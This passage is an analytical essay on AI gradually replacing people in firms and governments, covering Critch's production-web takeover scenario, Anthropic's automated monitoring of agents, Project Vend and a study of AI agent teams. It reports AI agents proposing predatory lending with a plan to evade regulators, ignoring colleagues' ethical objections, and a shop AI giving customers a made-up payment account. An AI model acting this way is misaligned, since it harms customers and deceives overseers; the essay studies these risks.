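In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagined a company that moves nearly all its decisions onto AI. The company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes that technology can improve the human race, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a very big yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football practice. The company exists mainly to make a profit, but at first it does so through people who want other things.

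The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm that searches for better battery designs, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with a program that runs businesses. Each step raises profits. Next, an investment fund run by an algorithm buys the company. Finally the mother drops out too, because the batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials between other companies. If this happens everywhere, banks run by algorithms lend to companies run by algorithms, which build mines, roads and robots for each other. The economy then grows quickly by every usual measure while making nothing that people want.

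Nobody in this story asks an AI to set the company's goals. The company seeks profit throughout, but it loses everything the people brought with them, such as the inventor's ideals and the workers' families. Tolland could likewise lose its habit of paying small hauliers within ten days if only the staff knew about it and nobody thought to write it into the planning system.

Alexander doubted parts of his own story. He reasoned that the first companies had to sell to humans and the next ones had to sell to companies that sold to humans, so every chain of customers should lead back to people. He thought the same should hold for shareholders, though he questioned whether this was right. But a closed loop could still form by accident, for example if one company turned steel into mining robots, another used mining robots to produce steel, and each accepted the other's product as payment. As a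 small real example of algorithms reacting to each other, he mentioned two pricing programs that accidentally pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. He also suggested that a chain might be a hundred companies long, with each one serving the next slightly badly, so that the last has almost nothing to do with anybody's needs.

A commenter named Graeme objected that consumers are the one part of the economy nobody can replace, since there are seven billion of them, and that the economy can change only as fast as people put AIs in charge. The point about speed is fair, but the number of consumers is less reassuring, because they influence companies only as far as they have money to spend. A company that began by selling to people can drop them if other companies pay more. So much depends on who owns the companies, and Alexander himself held that any non-human buyers would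 have only as much influence as their share of the money.

He also thought the scenario unlikely, because he expected superintelligence to emerge in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around ordinary AI. His scenario, like Kulveit's, requires a smooth takeoff.

### Why a firm might automate against its will

Alexander's company automates because each step is profitable. In the "production web", a scenario from AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), competition pushes even reluctant companies to automate. Several technology firms start selling software that studies a company's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that don't automate much of their decision-making begin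 to fall behind, so the rest automate too, and some replace even their chief executives.

In the story, the most automated companies negotiate and build faster, and start to trade mostly with each other. Within a few years, most have replaced all their human workers, who receive generous payoffs. Each company appears to be maximising production in its industry, but its real objectives lie in a large, opaque set of parameters that somebody tuned in the early days of the software. People get cheap goods, regulators lose track of what the companies are doing, and boards can no longer tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. Humans go extinct as the companies use up farmland, water and air.

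Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate instead of being bypassed, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and stricter countries relax theirs. He calls this kind of process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", meaning that it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people take the lead, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Competition is a similar control loop because it keeps rewarding faster production and eliminating slower production, including production by humans.

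Tolland's directors could decide tomorrow to keep humans in charge of pricing, but if their rivals' prices are a tenth lower, the decision might last only until the next bad quarter. Critch argues that it may be easier to change the conditions for all companies than to hold back one of them, just as it can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than just one person. He deliberately avoids calling the process itself an agent. A process can push every firm the same way without having beliefs or goals, just as a market can.

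The story has a serious gap, however. Competition explains why a company would automate, but not why it would turn against the people who own it. A company whose AI really does serve its owners could automate completely, trade at full speed with all the others, and still pass the proceeds on to its shareholders. The production web's ending also depends on the opaque objectives, which have drifted from what anyone intended. Competition probably makes that drift more likely, because a firm that stops to examine its software falls behind. But competition and drift are separate assumptions, so someone who thinks that developers will solve the problem of AI objectives has good reason to find the ending far-fetched, even if the first half of the story comes true.

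The first half also requires that companies that automate do better than those that don't.

### What companies have handed over so far

Company profits are a poor test of whether automation saves money. If all the firms in an industry cut their costs at the same time, competition makes them pass the savings on to customers, and profits need not rise. Firms may also automate because they are afraid of falling behind, and that fear would be enough to keep automation going for a while.

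Usage records give some idea of which of the four things firms have handed over. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, nearly eight in ten business interactions with Anthropic's AI model, Claude, were automated, and 44% of the traffic from companies' own software involved coding. "Automated" means roughly that the user passes a whole task to Claude instead of working through it together. The January 2026 edition of the same research, Anthropic's Economic Index, again found that automated use dominated the traffic from companies' software, and that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. A firm that sends Claude ten thousand invoices to sort adds ten thousand automated interactions to the count, but it has handed over only the carrying out of a task.

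The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, an unusual case because it builds the AI it uses. In September 2026 it published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does, on a scale from no AI involvement to AI working with no human in the loop. At the level called "collaborates", AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led less than 1% of this work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work had reached one of these two levels, and none of it was fully autonomous.

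On the four-part scale, "collaborates" mostly means carrying out tasks, with some advice, and "leads" means deciding within set goals, since the person supplies the goal in the prompt. At the top level, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes it, the AI would identify a problem, determine what work it required, develop and test a solution, and put it to use. Choosing which problems to work on is already part of setting goals, although the company would still set the larger goal of building a better model.

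Anthropic has also moved much of its control over AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, to automated systems. People still supervise the agents' work, but they see very little of it. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checked every action before it took effect, usually within seconds. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions Anthropic analysed that month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

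*Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, an article in The Decoder, describes a future Anthropic had sketched in which people keep control of direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic considered itself to be on this path, and human review of code had already become its bottleneck. A firm under pressure will want to automate the step that slows down the rest, which in this case is the human check.

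Anthropic did the rating itself, from internal records such as Slack messages, which is a reason to treat the 26% with some caution. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and said its own research showed that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. The index, which METR was not criticising, also depends on a company's judgement of its own work.

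METR later reviewed Anthropic's data and interviewed staff between August and October 2026, and published its findings on 5 November. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's central estimate as a speed-up of 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was highly uncertain about that share. In informal polls, some employees had put their own speed-up as high as twelve times, which lends some support to METR's doubts about surveys. METR also found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements. This seems slightly at odds with the claim that Claude "leads" a quarter of the work, but they could both be true if Claude leads many routine tasks while people keep the most important ones.

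Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

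Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on the AI industry to slow down on 12 September, in the middle of METR's review. His company was then developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. This is relevant to Critch's argument because it is what one would expect if competition can push a firm to move faster than its own leader thinks it should. The evidence is weak, though, since Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had ordinary reasons to hurry.

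### A shop with an AI in charge

Anthropic has also tried having an AI run a very small business. In Project Vend, a joint experiment with the AI testing company Andon Labs, an instance of Claude ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop was little more than a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude's task was to make a profit. It chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

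Claude lost money. When a customer asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, it enthusiastically ordered a batch and sold many of the cubes at a loss. It let customers talk it into discounts. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payment to an account it had made up.

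Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. It had brought in newer models, better tools for tracking customers and costs, and a second AI as chief executive to set targets for the shopkeeper. Weeks in which the shop sold at a loss largely stopped. Anthropic gave much of the credit to dull procedures, such as making the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before it quoted them. The AI chief executive helped much less, because it approved most of the requests for lenient treatment that reached it. (How teams of AIs behave as organisations is a subject of its own.)

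Project Vend is a clear case of deciding within set goals. It also shows that a firm need not hand over the four things in order, because Claude made the decisions while people carried out the tasks. The shop did better once it had decision rules, and in this it resembled French's corporation, whose agency lies in such rules. But the project is a weak basis for predictions about real firms. Its customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed trying to fool Claude, which made the job harder than running an ordinary shop, but nobody's livelihood depended on the result and Anthropic could absorb any loss.

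### Cabinets and ministries

Governments have made bolder announcements than companies. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister with responsibility for public procurement. He promised it would make public tenders completely free of corruption. Until then, Diella had helped citizens obtain official documents as an assistant on the government's website.

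On the four-part scale, the assistant on the website carried out tasks, while the minister was supposed to decide within set goals. Rama's announcement was a promise about future tenders and gave no count of any that Diella had already decided. The decree behind the appointment also made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Even an incorruptible judge of tenders can apply only the criteria it receives, so corruption could move from the decision to the goal. If an official writes a road-building specification that only one company can meet, that company will win even if Diella scores every bid fairly.

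In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a more modest formal role for AI. A national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and government companies. It would analyse decisions as ministers made them and give technical advice. Its title and duties are advisory, but whether it remains an adviser in practice depends, as with the purchasing manager's 200 contracts, on how often the ministers disagree with the system and what happens when they do.

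The best example of a state handing over decisions with a documented result is older and involved no AI in the modern sense. From 2015, Australia's government used an automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it thought people should not have received. The scheme took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the figures differed, the person had to prove the scheme wrong or repay the money. Previously, staff had investigated such differences.

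The arithmetic fails for anyone with uneven earnings. A student might earn A$13,000 between January and June, then lose her job and claim benefits from July to December, correctly reporting no income for those months. The scheme would average her earnings to A$500 a fortnight across the whole year and calculate that she had been overpaid. A federal judge approving a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

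Robodebt was a case of deciding within set goals. Ministers and officials wanted savings in the welfare budget, and a formula decided who owed what. The formula needed no intelligence, which suggests that the ability of AI systems is not the only limit on how fast a state will hand over its decisions. A government can hand them over early and badly if the savings look large enough. The government had time to react. People were complaining in public by the beginning of 2017, but it kept using the method until late 2019.

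## Whether the same agent survives gradual replacement

Australia's government was still the same government after a formula took over the work of staff who investigated welfare payments. Few people would deny that a firm is still the same firm after it automates its invoices. It is less clear whether an organization remains the same agent if the replacement continues until no people are left. The legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen imagined such a company in *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* (1986).

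### The Personless Corporation

Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, retells the story of Rupert Personless, an entrepreneur who sets up a company with partners to make small widgets. The company hires workers, runs several factories and eventually sells shares to the public. The shareholders multiply, the founders retire, and professional managers take control. Then the company buys back all its shares, so nobody owns it. It dismisses all its employees and hands all management powers to computers.

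The company goes on making small widgets. It can still enforce its contracts and defend its property, and it must still honour its agreements. It even continues to support political candidates who favour its business and to give money to local charities. Later it runs into financial trouble, and its computers sell shares to outsiders. The new owners bring back human managers, who hire staff again, and in law it has been one company throughout.

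Dan-Cohen wrote that full automation did not change the company's legal status "in any important way". He concluded that an "intelligent machine" is a better picture of a corporation than a person is. If we call a corporation a person, we tend to treat it like an individual and overlook how it is organised, whereas picturing it as a machine draws our attention to its organisation. Laukyte (2021), in *The intelligent machine*, adds that for Dan-Cohen corporations can justify their rights by their usefulness to society but not, as individuals can, by their own autonomy. He left some room, however, for corporate claims that resemble those of individuals.

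According to Reyes, legal scholars often play the story down as implausible. She cites one who remarked that the story involves a corporation with no human involvement, but who still found it useful. Reyes replies that machine learning and blockchains, which are shared ledgers that can also run programs, now make nearly real versions of the company possible.

A more serious weakness of the story is that Dan-Cohen assumes the computers run the company well and gives the company almost no character to lose. A firm that only ever wanted to make small widgets will look much the same under any competent management. Tolland Freight is a better test because it has policies that new management could abandon, such as paying small hauliers within ten days and refusing to carry weapons.

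The law also requires a weaker kind of sameness than we need here. Tretyakov (2016), in *Corporate Identity and Group Dignity*, separates numerical identity (being one and the same thing) from qualitative identity (sharing properties). A broken watch is numerically the same watch, although it no longer tells the time. Once it is taken apart, the heap of pieces is not the same watch in either sense. A court wants to know whether the company in front of it is numerically the one that signed the contract. To be the same agent, a company must also keep its goals, commitments and ways of deciding. Tretyakov thinks the choice of which properties determine identity is always subjective, but these three are reasonable because hauliers, customers and staff can use them to judge what to expect from the company.

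### One role at a time

We can build an argument that the organisation would remain the same agent from four premises:

1. An organisation is the agent it is because of its goals, records, rules and ways of deciding.
2. These do not depend on who or what carries them out.
3. AI can take over the organisation's roles one at a time.
4. No single replacement turns the organisation into a different agent.

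If all four are true, the organisation is still the same agent when the last person leaves.

Suppose Tolland's 300 staff fill 100 roles and AI takes over five roles every quarter, so the process takes five years. AI takes over dispatch in the first few quarters, and the lorries keep going to the same places. In quarter 6 it takes over accounts, with an instruction to pay small hauliers within ten days. It receives the pricing rules in quarter 9 and the list of goods that Tolland won't carry in quarter 13. It takes over the annual plan in quarter 19 and the directors' seats in quarter 20. Each time, the new system receives the old instructions and follows them. If somebody claims that Tolland became a different agent along the way, a defender of the argument can ask in which quarter this happened.

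The pace isn't unusual either. Replacing five roles in a hundred each quarter adds up to a fifth of the firm a year, and many firms lose that share of their staff through ordinary resignations without anyone doubting that they are the same firm. In the ancient puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, the owners replace every plank of a ship one by one, and philosophers ask whether it is still the same ship. Overthinking It's *The Ship of Theseus and the Toronto Maple Leafs* (2013) applies the puzzle to an ice hockey club, which replaces every player, coach, manager, trainer and scout over the years while its fans still support the same team.

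An organisation can survive the replacement of all its members and still not be the same agent in the sense that concerns us. The Bank of England opened in 1694 as a private company that lent the government money for a war with France. The state took ownership of it in 1946, and it now sets interest rates to control inflation. We still call it the same bank, but its goals have changed so much that its survival is weak evidence that the same agent has persisted.

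Ordinary staff turnover also differs from replacement by AI. A new dispatcher at Tolland sits beside people who have been there for years and learns how they do things. She also shares much with the person she replaces, including an upbringing, a need for wages and some idea of what decent people refuse to do. Firms have not had to write these things down because every recruit already had them. Centuries of turnover therefore show that a firm can survive replacing people with other people, but the argument must also show that it can survive replacing them with AI.

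### Members, positions and charters

Philosophers disagree about whether an organisation's identity depends on its members. Some hold that a group consists of its members, so a journal's editorial board becomes a different board when one editor replaces another. Others hold that a group is a structure of positions that different people can fill. Lasagni (2022), in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, defends a version of the second view but doesn't think members are always replaceable. The band Florence and the Machine has changed its musicians and remained the same band, but it probably wouldn't survive the replacement of Florence Welch, because its structure has a place that only she can fill. Lasagni suggests that the Italian party Forza Italia may have depended on Silvio Berlusconi in the same way. The party carried on after Berlusconi died in 2023, so either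 he was replaceable or it is now a different party with the same name.

A position can also require a certain kind of occupant. In Lasagni's account, only individuals or other groups occupy the positions in an organised group. If an AI system is neither, replacing Tolland's staff with AI leaves their positions empty. A defender of continuity could answer that the dispatch desk only ever needed somebody or something to send lorries to the right place. That seems correct for dispatch, but it is less convincing for the employee representative's seat on the board.

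Lasagni also argues that a group survives the structural changes that its foundations allow. A committee that adopts unanimous voting remains the same committee if its charter leaves the voting method open, but becomes a different one if the charter forbids unanimous voting. By this test, Tolland survives if its founding documents allow the board to delegate work to AI.

However, documents that loose would probably also allow Tolland to pay its hauliers after ninety days. Under this test, the group can persist while the agent acquires different goals. Lasagni also acknowledges that some of a group's foundations are unwritten beliefs and habits, which are hard to identify.

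### What the files leave out

The claim that goals, records and rules don't depend on who carries them out is most convincing for whatever an organisation has written down. Software engineers already rely on something similar. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) points out that many systems store an AI agent's identity outside the underlying model, which implies that one can swap the model and keep the agent. It also describes an experiment in which Goyal and Ray upgraded an agent's model and compared four ways of storing its memory. Records in a fixed format carried over reliably, but with condensed notes in ordinary language, accuracy shifted by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on which model replaced which.

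A firm's most useful knowledge is often in the second form or not written down. Tolland's files may include the note "check with Marsh Haulage before snow" but not what to check. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measures what is lost when an AI agent leaves its successor only a short account of its experience. All six models tested lost something at the handover. A chain of eight agents did about as well as a single agent after four lives, so about half the benefit of experience was lost. People write poor handover notes too, but a new purchasing manager can usually phone the previous one with questions.

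A group's rules survive the replacement of its members better than the members' experience does. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built teams of AI coding agents that turned repeated mishaps into team rules. If one agent kept changing shared code and breaking another's work, for example, the team could require a second member to review such changes. The researchers then gave new teams the rules, but none of the old teams' code or private memories. New teams with no inherited rules scored 25.4% on tests of whether their software behaved correctly. Teams that could read the rules scored 34.6%, and teams whose software also applied the rules scored 41.2%.

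These results support the argument for continuity, because what the old team had learned was still useful after every member had gone. They also suggest that rules may carry over better when machinery applies them than when each newcomer has to read and remember them. But nearly nine in ten of the rules that took hold dealt with reviewing code, releasing it, or providing evidence that it worked, so they covered the teams' methods rather than their goals. And because the old and new members were all AI systems, the experiment is closer to a firm changing its AI supplier than to one replacing its people.

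Another experiment suggests that inherited memories can influence an AI agent's behavior more than the written description of its character. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which researchers gave two agents the memories and conversation history of other agents but left their character descriptions unchanged. Both agents then followed the memories, and all 88 passages of recorded reasoning sounded more like the agent whose memories had been transferred than like an untouched copy of the recipient. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that a new model may adopt an old model's habits of reasoning if it inherits the old model's working history.

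If this also holds in real organisations, an AI system that takes over as credit controller will be guided mainly by what its predecessors left behind. That helps continuity when one AI system succeeds another, because the first can leave a full record of its reasoning. A human credit controller leaves emails and spreadsheets that omit most of her reasons. The greatest loss would therefore come when an AI system first replaces a person in the role, and later handovers might lose much less.

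Healthy profits at Tolland would be little evidence that the firm still knew what its purchasing manager knew. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) makes a similar point about a study of 5,172 customer-support staff, in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15%. It points out that figures like this measure how people perform with the AI, not what ability would be left without it.

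### The clerk who refuses

Conscience is even harder to record in a file than knowledge. Suppose a customer asks Tolland to deliver 400 small electric motors, and a dispatcher realises that they are for attack drones. Motors aren't on the list of forbidden goods, but she turns the job down because she knows what the founder meant, or simply because she doesn't want to do it. *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms* (2021) raises the concern that algorithmic calculation may replace human judgement while people keep only the illusion of control, and that this could change morality fundamentally and perhaps irreversibly. It is an argumentative essay and reports no measurements.

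One could reply that AI systems might also have something like a conscience, and that a well-trained system might notice the drones more reliably than a tired dispatcher. One could also deny that the dispatcher's conscience belongs to Tolland. If the directors want the contract and she blocks it, she looks more like an obstacle to the firm's goals than a part of them.

The second reply leaves out part of how firms decide. When a plan needs forty people to carry it out, the directors have to choose one those people will accept. They may drop an idea before it reaches a meeting because they know how the depot staff would react. The staff's power to refuse is therefore part of Tolland's way of deciding, even though it isn't in any written rule. If AI systems that always comply take over all forty roles, every written rule can stay the same and Tolland will still decide differently. This is a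 stronger objection to the second premise than the loss of know-how, because better records would not fix it. Tolland would have to build the power to refuse into the new systems, and its directors might not want to.

### Small steps and sudden ones

The third premise, that AI can take over one role at a time, fits the start of the replacement better than its later stages. By quarter 15, AI systems fill 75 of Tolland's roles, and one supplier's model may well run all of them. A new version of that model would then replace the decision-maker in all 75 roles over a weekend. A human firm would need a mass resignation to lose so many decision-makers at once. Tolland could limit the risk by using several suppliers or by testing each new version before adopting it, but both cost money.

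The fourth premise fails for a different reason. Suppose the systems installed each quarter hold on to cash a little longer, so that Tolland pays its hauliers four days later than in the quarter before. After one quarter it pays in 14 days, and nobody would call it a different agent. The same is true of each later quarter. But after 20 quarters it pays in 90 days, and the haulier who relied on Tolland to get through the winter has gone out of business. Each change was too small to matter, but together they have destroyed one of the commitments that made Tolland the agent it was.

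An agent may not survive a series of changes even if no single change ends it. Tolland could have become a different agent even if nobody can name the quarter in which that happened, just as a child becomes an adult though nobody can name the day. Being the same agent probably comes in degrees. After 20 quarters, Tolland might still refuse to carry weapons, have a weaker preference for regional trade, and no longer pay promptly.

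Companies run by people also drift in this way, as the Bank of England did over three centuries. AI might even reduce the drift. A payment system applies the ten-day rule automatically, and an auditor could compare Tolland's conduct each quarter with its conduct before the transition began, not just with the previous quarter. But this only helps if somebody cares about the old Tolland and has the authority to act on the comparison. In a human firm, a long-serving employee often does this without being asked, but the last such employee at Tolland leaves in quarter 20.

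### Uploading Google

Uploading a person would mean copying the workings of their brain into a computer, which would then carry on as that person. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, bets that it is "easier to upload Google, than to upload you". He regards corporations as "somewhat substrate-invariant agents", meaning that they can stay roughly the same agents whatever they run on. He argues that a brain is good at running the person it belongs to but isn't a great place to run a corporation, which has to spread its thinking over many brains. This creates coordination problems, loses information and delays decisions.

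The bet looks fairly safe compared with uploading a person. Nobody knows how to copy a human mind, while much of the knowledge in a company like Google is already in documents and code. The standard for success is also lower, because a person considering uploading would want to know whether she would still be there to experience anything afterwards, and hardly anyone asks this about Google.

Kulveit's reason can also be used against him. If Google decides things by having many people consider them, then the delays and disagreements are part of how it decides. A doubtful project that would have been dropped after six months of meetings might be approved in an afternoon without them. The company would be faster and perhaps better run, but the qualities that make AI attractive to it would also make it less like its old self.

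One could test Kulveit's bet on a single department. For a year, an AI version with access to all the department's records would decide the same cases as the staff, without its decisions taking effect. Agreement on routine cases would prove little, because the records cover them. Cases without precedent, and cases in which the staff turned down money, would be more informative. If the AI version kept deciding those cases differently from the staff, even after being given more records, then part of what the company wants is in its people. It would also count against Kulveit if firms that lost most of their experienced staff at once, but kept all their files, usually changed their character. Either result would undermine the more important idea behind the bet, that a corporation remains the same agent when it is uploaded, though neither would show that people are easier to upload than companies.

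Copying raises a further problem. Suppose a thief copies all of Tolland's systems and uses them to start a second haulage firm. The new firm has Tolland's goals, records, rules and ways of deciding, so the first two premises seem to make it Tolland as well, even though the two firms compete for the same customers. The premises must therefore be incomplete. Ritchie, whose work Lasagni builds on, suggests that a group's persistence plausibly depends in part on its causal origin, which would give us a reason to count the original firm as Tolland rather than the thief's copy. Causal origin helps less if Tolland deliberately splits into two firms with equal shares of its history.

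*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through their own corporations, called A-corps, and that an AI survives as long as its A-corp persists. In practice, this lets creditors identify which copy owes them money. But the Tolland that pays after ninety days and buys up its rivals would still count as the same company under this test, because its registration never lapsed.

### States

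In his interview with Filan, Kulveit mentioned states and corporations together and did not ask whether they would survive gradual replacement equally well. They may not, because officials and citizens contribute different things to a state's thinking.

The argument for continuity is strongest for officials, because public offices have rules and files so that they can outlast the people in them. *Dissertation Summary*, a philosopher's outline of research on how groups persist, gives the example of the United States Senate, which is the same Senate as in 2014 even though John McCain is no longer a member. A tax office that replaces its inspectors with AI could keep its powers, procedures and targets, and might even become a more extreme version of itself. *Machines Bureaucracies and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that mixing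 machines, bureaucracies and markets amplifies characteristics in each. If so, an office that already put its paperwork ahead of the people who fill it in would do so even more.

Citizens are harder to replace. In a democracy they don't only supply information about what they want; they also argue, change their minds and give the state new goals. Suppose a government cancels elections because an AI system can predict every result correctly. On the first day, its policies are all ones the voters would have chosen. After ten years without campaigns, people have had much less reason to form political opinions, and the system is mostly extrapolating from opinions they held long ago. But the state had already changed on the first day, because "the citizens decide" is a rule about who decides. The premise that rules don't depend on who carries them out is false for rules of that kind.

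One objection is that a state can lawfully change even this rule. After a referendum in 2020, Italy cut its parliament from 945 members to 600. Lasagni counts the smaller parliament as the same one because the constitution allowed the change. But the reform also amended the relevant articles of the constitution, so the foundations changed along with the structure. If any lawful amendment preserves a state's identity, a state could amend its constitution to replace the voters with a forecasting system and still count as the same state. Lasagni leaves open how to treat a group whose foundations change. Aristotle took a stricter view in the *Politics*, holding that a city becomes a different city when its form of government changes, even if the same people live within the same walls.

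An autocracy that never asked its citizens what they wanted loses less when they stop doing its thinking. It could keep its goals and its ruler, which makes it more like a company than a democracy is. But a ruler who governs through 50,000 officials has to give orders that most of them will carry out, just as Tolland's directors had to make plans that the depot would accept. Once AI systems fill those posts, the ruler can give orders that he would previously have held back.

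## Whether an organisation of AIs acts as one agent

A ruler who fills 50,000 posts with AI systems gains an obedient state only if those systems work together. Similarly, once Tolland Freight's last employee has left, the company could have a capable AI system in every role and still fail to act as one agent if those systems work against each other. There are good reasons to think that AI staff would work together better than people do, but experiments with teams of AI agents have had mixed results.

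### A company made of copies

A firm run by people loses money because its staff don't all share its goals. Suppose a depot manager at Tolland earns a bonus of 2% of her depot's revenue, and a customer offers £1,000 for a job that will cost Tolland £1,050. She accepts because the job earns her £20. Tolland loses £50 on the job and another £20 on her bonus. It could check every job first, but if a check costs £5 and only one job in fifty is this bad, it would spend £250 to save £70, so it puts up with the loss.

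Economists call such losses agency costs. They include what a firm spends on watching and rewarding its staff, and what it still loses when they act in their own interest. An "agent" here is anyone who acts on someone else's behalf, so the term has little to do with whether Tolland itself is an agent. Poor communication also costs money, even when everybody is loyal. A manager who wants only the best for Tolland will still accept the bad job if nobody has told her that diesel has gone up.

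The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, expects most of these losses to disappear in a company where AIs hold every job. His example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees. But Google could run as many copies of an AI Pichai as its computers allowed. The copies could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review the code, answer customers and negotiate contracts. They would all follow the same plan, and every employee would work only for the company's profit.

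The copies would also share what they learned. A central AI would send out specialised versions of itself and later reabsorb their experience, partly by exchanging the models' internal representations instead of sentences. Patel thinks this would end almost all miscommunication. A company could also copy its successful teams. Patel borrows the writer Gwern Branwen's observation that even exceptional companies cannot reproduce themselves, because they consist of people, who are hard to copy. If one of Tolland's depots ran unusually well under AI, Tolland could run the same team in every depot by the end of the week.

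A company like this would be a more unified agent than any that has existed. However, Patel is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work, and he assumes AI that can do basically anything a human can. He also notes a large exception in a footnote. The AI managers would know everything about the company while its shareholders would know as little as they do now, so the conflict of interest between managers and owners would get worse even as agency costs in the depots fell.

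Copies also share a goal only as long as they have the same information and instructions. Suppose Tolland tells one copy to keep the lorries full and another to protect Tolland's cash. They will disagree about the £1,000 job, although each would have taken the other's side if given the other's instructions. Patel's own company would be full of specialised copies, so it would have this problem throughout.

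### Twelve tasks for a team and for a single agent

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of AI agents makes the same choices as one agent built on the same model. In their AI organisations, agents with different roles communicated and worked towards a common goal. The single agent received the same task. In the consultancy tasks, it also received a list of the roles and an instruction to simulate the discussion before writing its answer.

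Ten of the twelve tasks went to a simulated consultancy in which managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and wrote a proposal for a client. Each scenario came from a major enforcement action by a different US federal agency, so the client always had a profitable option that a regulator had alleged to be illegal. The other two tasks went to a software team with a project manager and several coders. One was to build a system that recommended news articles, and the false articles attracted more views. The other was to build a system that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

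An AI grader gave the consultancy's proposals a business score and an ethics score. The business score was based on criteria from consulting competitions, such as innovation and cost savings. The ethics score was based on eight criteria adapted from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, including dignity, non-discrimination and personal freedom. It therefore measures how well the agents kept to their developer's standard, not whether they were ethical in every sense. For the software tasks, instead of using a grader, Shen and colleagues ran the finished programs and measured page views against the share of misinformation, and cost per patient against the share of sepsis cases missed. They converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

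With the model Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than the single agents. The difference was especially large when a regional bank asked how to make its consumer loans more profitable. As Shen and colleagues describe in a blog post, the single agent recognised that targeting the most profitable customers would be predatory lending, and proposed programmes to improve customers' financial health instead. The single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. The organisation proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans that would refinance automatically, and it included a plan to keep regulators from looking too closely. The organisation scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics.

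Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues removed all the refusals, the gap only fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. They also asked human raters to judge 74 proposals without knowing where each came from. The raters were crowdworkers, not experts in ethics, and they agreed only moderately with the AI grader about individual proposals, but they also scored the organisations lower, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for the single agents.

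The transcripts suggest two causes. First, when a manager splits up a task, each agent sees only its own part, and constraints that nobody writes into that part tend to get lost. An agent projecting the bank's revenue has no obvious reason to ask who will pay that money. Second, objections had no effect. When agents raised ethical concerns, their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software team, one coder had developed a fairly balanced way to rank news but then approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

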